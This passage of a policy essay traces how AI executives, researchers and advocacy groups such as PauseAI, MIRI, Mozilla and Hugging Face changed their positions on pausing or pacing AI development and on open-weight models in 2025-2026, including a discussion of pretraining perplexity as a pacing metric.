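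He drew on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety rules. He wrote that companies given a fixed list of requirements could easily spend 95% of their effort on items that turned out to matter very little, and later discover that some of the largest risks weren't on the list. Laws are also much harder to amend than a company's own rules. For these reasons he had mixed feelings about California's Senate Bill 1047. In 2025 Anthropic backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents.

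Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, changed Amodei's assessment. The model could find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Firefox's makers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. Amodei concluded that the dangers were now definite enough to regulate. He proposed that outside testers examine every model above a compute threshold and that the government be able to block its release, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft.

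In early June, Anthropic had already called for a slowdown or suspension, according to an AFP report cited by Khaleej Times. Amodei's legislative proposals that month covered only testing models and blocking releases. He wrote that stricter measures might become necessary soon, but that governments should not act ahead of the evidence. By September he wanted limits on the pace of AI progress.

Amodei's broader goal changed much less. In February 2025 he had hoped that chip controls would give the United States a lead, and that it could use part of that lead to make its systems safe. In May 2026 Anthropic still recommended measures that might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It argued that companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models faster, with fewer checks. The September essay proposed using some of the lead, because Amodei had come to believe that the danger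 was close and that researchers could now make good use of extra time. He cited Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and the automation of AI research, none of which was an open-weight release.

### New reasons for openness

Chinese open models affected Andrew Ng's argument but not his conclusion. In 2023 he opposed the pause mainly because it would delay benefits in fields such as education and health care. In *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* (2025), written the week after the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, he warned that China now had a path to overtake the United States. He wanted democracies to remove obstacles to AI and invest in open science and technology.

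Ng thought that openness helped China move faster. American companies keep their methods secret, so knowledge spreads slowly and they pay enormous sums to hire people who know what a competitor did. Chinese companies publish more, undercut each other's prices and poach each other's staff. If he is right, Chinese laboratories learn a good deal from one another, and an American halt would slow them less than if they only copied American models.

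Another part of Ng's essay weakens the case against a short pause. He rejected the idea that AI is a race with a finish line, because AI improves continuously and a small advantage brings only a proportionate gain in wealth and power. By that reasoning, a country that paused for six months would lose something but not everything, though Ng would still count the loss as a reason not to pause.

Mozilla and Hugging Face also kept their position, but the arguments for it changed. Mozilla's joint statement of 2023 defended openness as a route to safety. Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025) urged the EU's leaders to adopt a five-point plan that would give Europe technology it could "trust, shape and truly call its own". Hugging Face, Mistral and the German image-generation company Black Forest Labs signed it. Eight months later, all four were among the original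 signatories of "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Microsoft and Nvidia published.

An open model can make Europeans less dependent on American companies and help American companies compete with Chinese ones, so the signatories did not contradict themselves. But when people defend one policy as good for safety, for European independence and for American leadership, they probably supported the policy first and then chose reasons to suit each audience. None of these texts takes a position on slowing AI.

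### What PauseAI and MIRI want for open models

PauseAI says that its goal, which it described in a later announcement as a global pause on developing frontier models, has stayed the same since its founding in May 2023. Its plan for achieving that goal changed. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI (2024) expected a summit to produce a treaty that every UN member would sign. In a version dated February 2025, PauseAI (2025) wrote that the summits had achieved nothing binding and that ordinary treaty-making might take too long. It wanted a faster process instead, one that involved both the United States and China and that no single country could veto.

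The wording of the limit changed too. The earlier proposal covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and the later one covers "the most powerful general AI systems". Both would stop the training of any general model that meets one of three conditions, unless its safety can be guaranteed:

| Condition | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| More than 10¹² parameters | 6.7 × 10¹¹ |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
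| Expected to score above 86% on MMLU (in the 2024 version, to exceed GPT-4) | 88.5% |

The limit covers DeepSeek-V3 only because of its exam score. The third condition therefore covers efficient models that a limit on compute would not, but a regulator would have to predict the score before training began. The condition also fits poorly with PauseAI's statement that it would ban "only the largest, general models", since smaller models score above 86% as methods improve.

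PauseAI's proposal would require an international agency to approve every deployment after testing the model for dangerous capabilities. The proposal contains no rule about publishing weights, but publishing a model presumably counts as deploying it, so developers could still release open models that passed. The agency would also have to approve training runs above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of 1 billion parameters, which nearly every model in the Qwen3 family exceeds.

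For the longer term, PauseAI suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and of techniques that greatly change what people can do with existing models. The second limit could affect open-weight users directly, since it might well cover programs like llama.cpp, which let people run LLaMA on laptops.

MIRI has consistently wanted a worldwide halt. Between 2023 and 2025 its researchers made the demand more precise, with limits on chips, training runs and research. Nate Soares welcomed the employees' pacing statement in July 2026 but still wanted it to mention stopping.

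Most AI safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral" on open weights, according to Astral Codex Ten. Its author, Scott Alexander, once objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open, announced a decade earlier, because he expected advanced AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and turn anyone into a frontier developer. He dropped the objection after it became clear that improving a model takes enormous computing power.

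danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, used the same fact to argue that governments could stop frontier development without banning open weights. Current open models can't improve themselves, and the people who download them lack the computing power to do it. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, and disclosed this at the start. The interest is real, but the argument also asks for a halt that would deprive such a company of stronger models to serve.

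### From "pause" to "pacing"

"Pacing" is partly a new name for slowing down and partly a new demand. Altman changed only the wording when he refused to say "deceleration", since any agreement to advance less quickly is a deceleration. Amodei's plan was different from a pause because it would let laboratories keep training stronger models.

The milder word became common among AI executives, but some politicians kept asking for a pause. Ansari used the word "pause" in November 2026, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

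Companies that want to limit a pace need a way to measure it. In late November, as Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reported, OpenAI published figures on the perplexity of its models in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. It asked other companies to do the same and proposed the measure as a basis for pacing. Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text:

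perplexity = e^L

L is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. If p is always one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as though the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so laboratories could agree on how far it may fall each year.

Unlike a limit on compute, this limit would also count progress from better methods. Anyone could check a published base model, while a closed laboratory would have to let inspectors in. But the comparison works only if everyone uses the same text and allows for differences in how models divide it into tokens. Pretraining perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became much better at mathematics without any new pretraining, and a laboratory could make similar gains while its official pace stayed at zero.

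### Evidence and commercial interest

Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, accused all sides of the open-weights debate of self-interest. He is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind. In his view, open models threaten the high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is large enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models. Artzi also included academics like himself, whose research depends on open weights.

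These interests match most of the positions on open release, but they explain less well why people changed their minds about speed. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to closed models throughout these years, but their leaders called for slower frontier development only in 2026. Critics can answer that the companies' situation had changed, since cheap Chinese models were now competing with theirs and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. These changes would explain why the companies wanted to hold back competitors, which a slowdown that bound everyone might do. They do not explain well why Anthropic postponed one of its own training runs before any rule required it.

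The timing suggests that evidence influenced these changes. Amodei asked for binding tests after Mythos, and Altman spoke of pacing within days of disclosing the Hugging Face attack. But people drew different lessons from the same events. Hugging Face, the victim of that attack, signed the open-weights letter the same week. An open model had helped it investigate, so it could reasonably see the attack as an argument for openness.

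Commitments that require a sacrifice are better evidence of a changed mind than signatures. Musk's three words did not commit SpaceX to anything, and Meta could sign the open-weights letter while keeping Muse Spark closed. Anthropic gave something up by postponing a training run, and OpenAI would too by taking the similar step it announced. OpenAI's decision not to list its shares is harder to judge, because Altman also said the company felt no pressure to list them.
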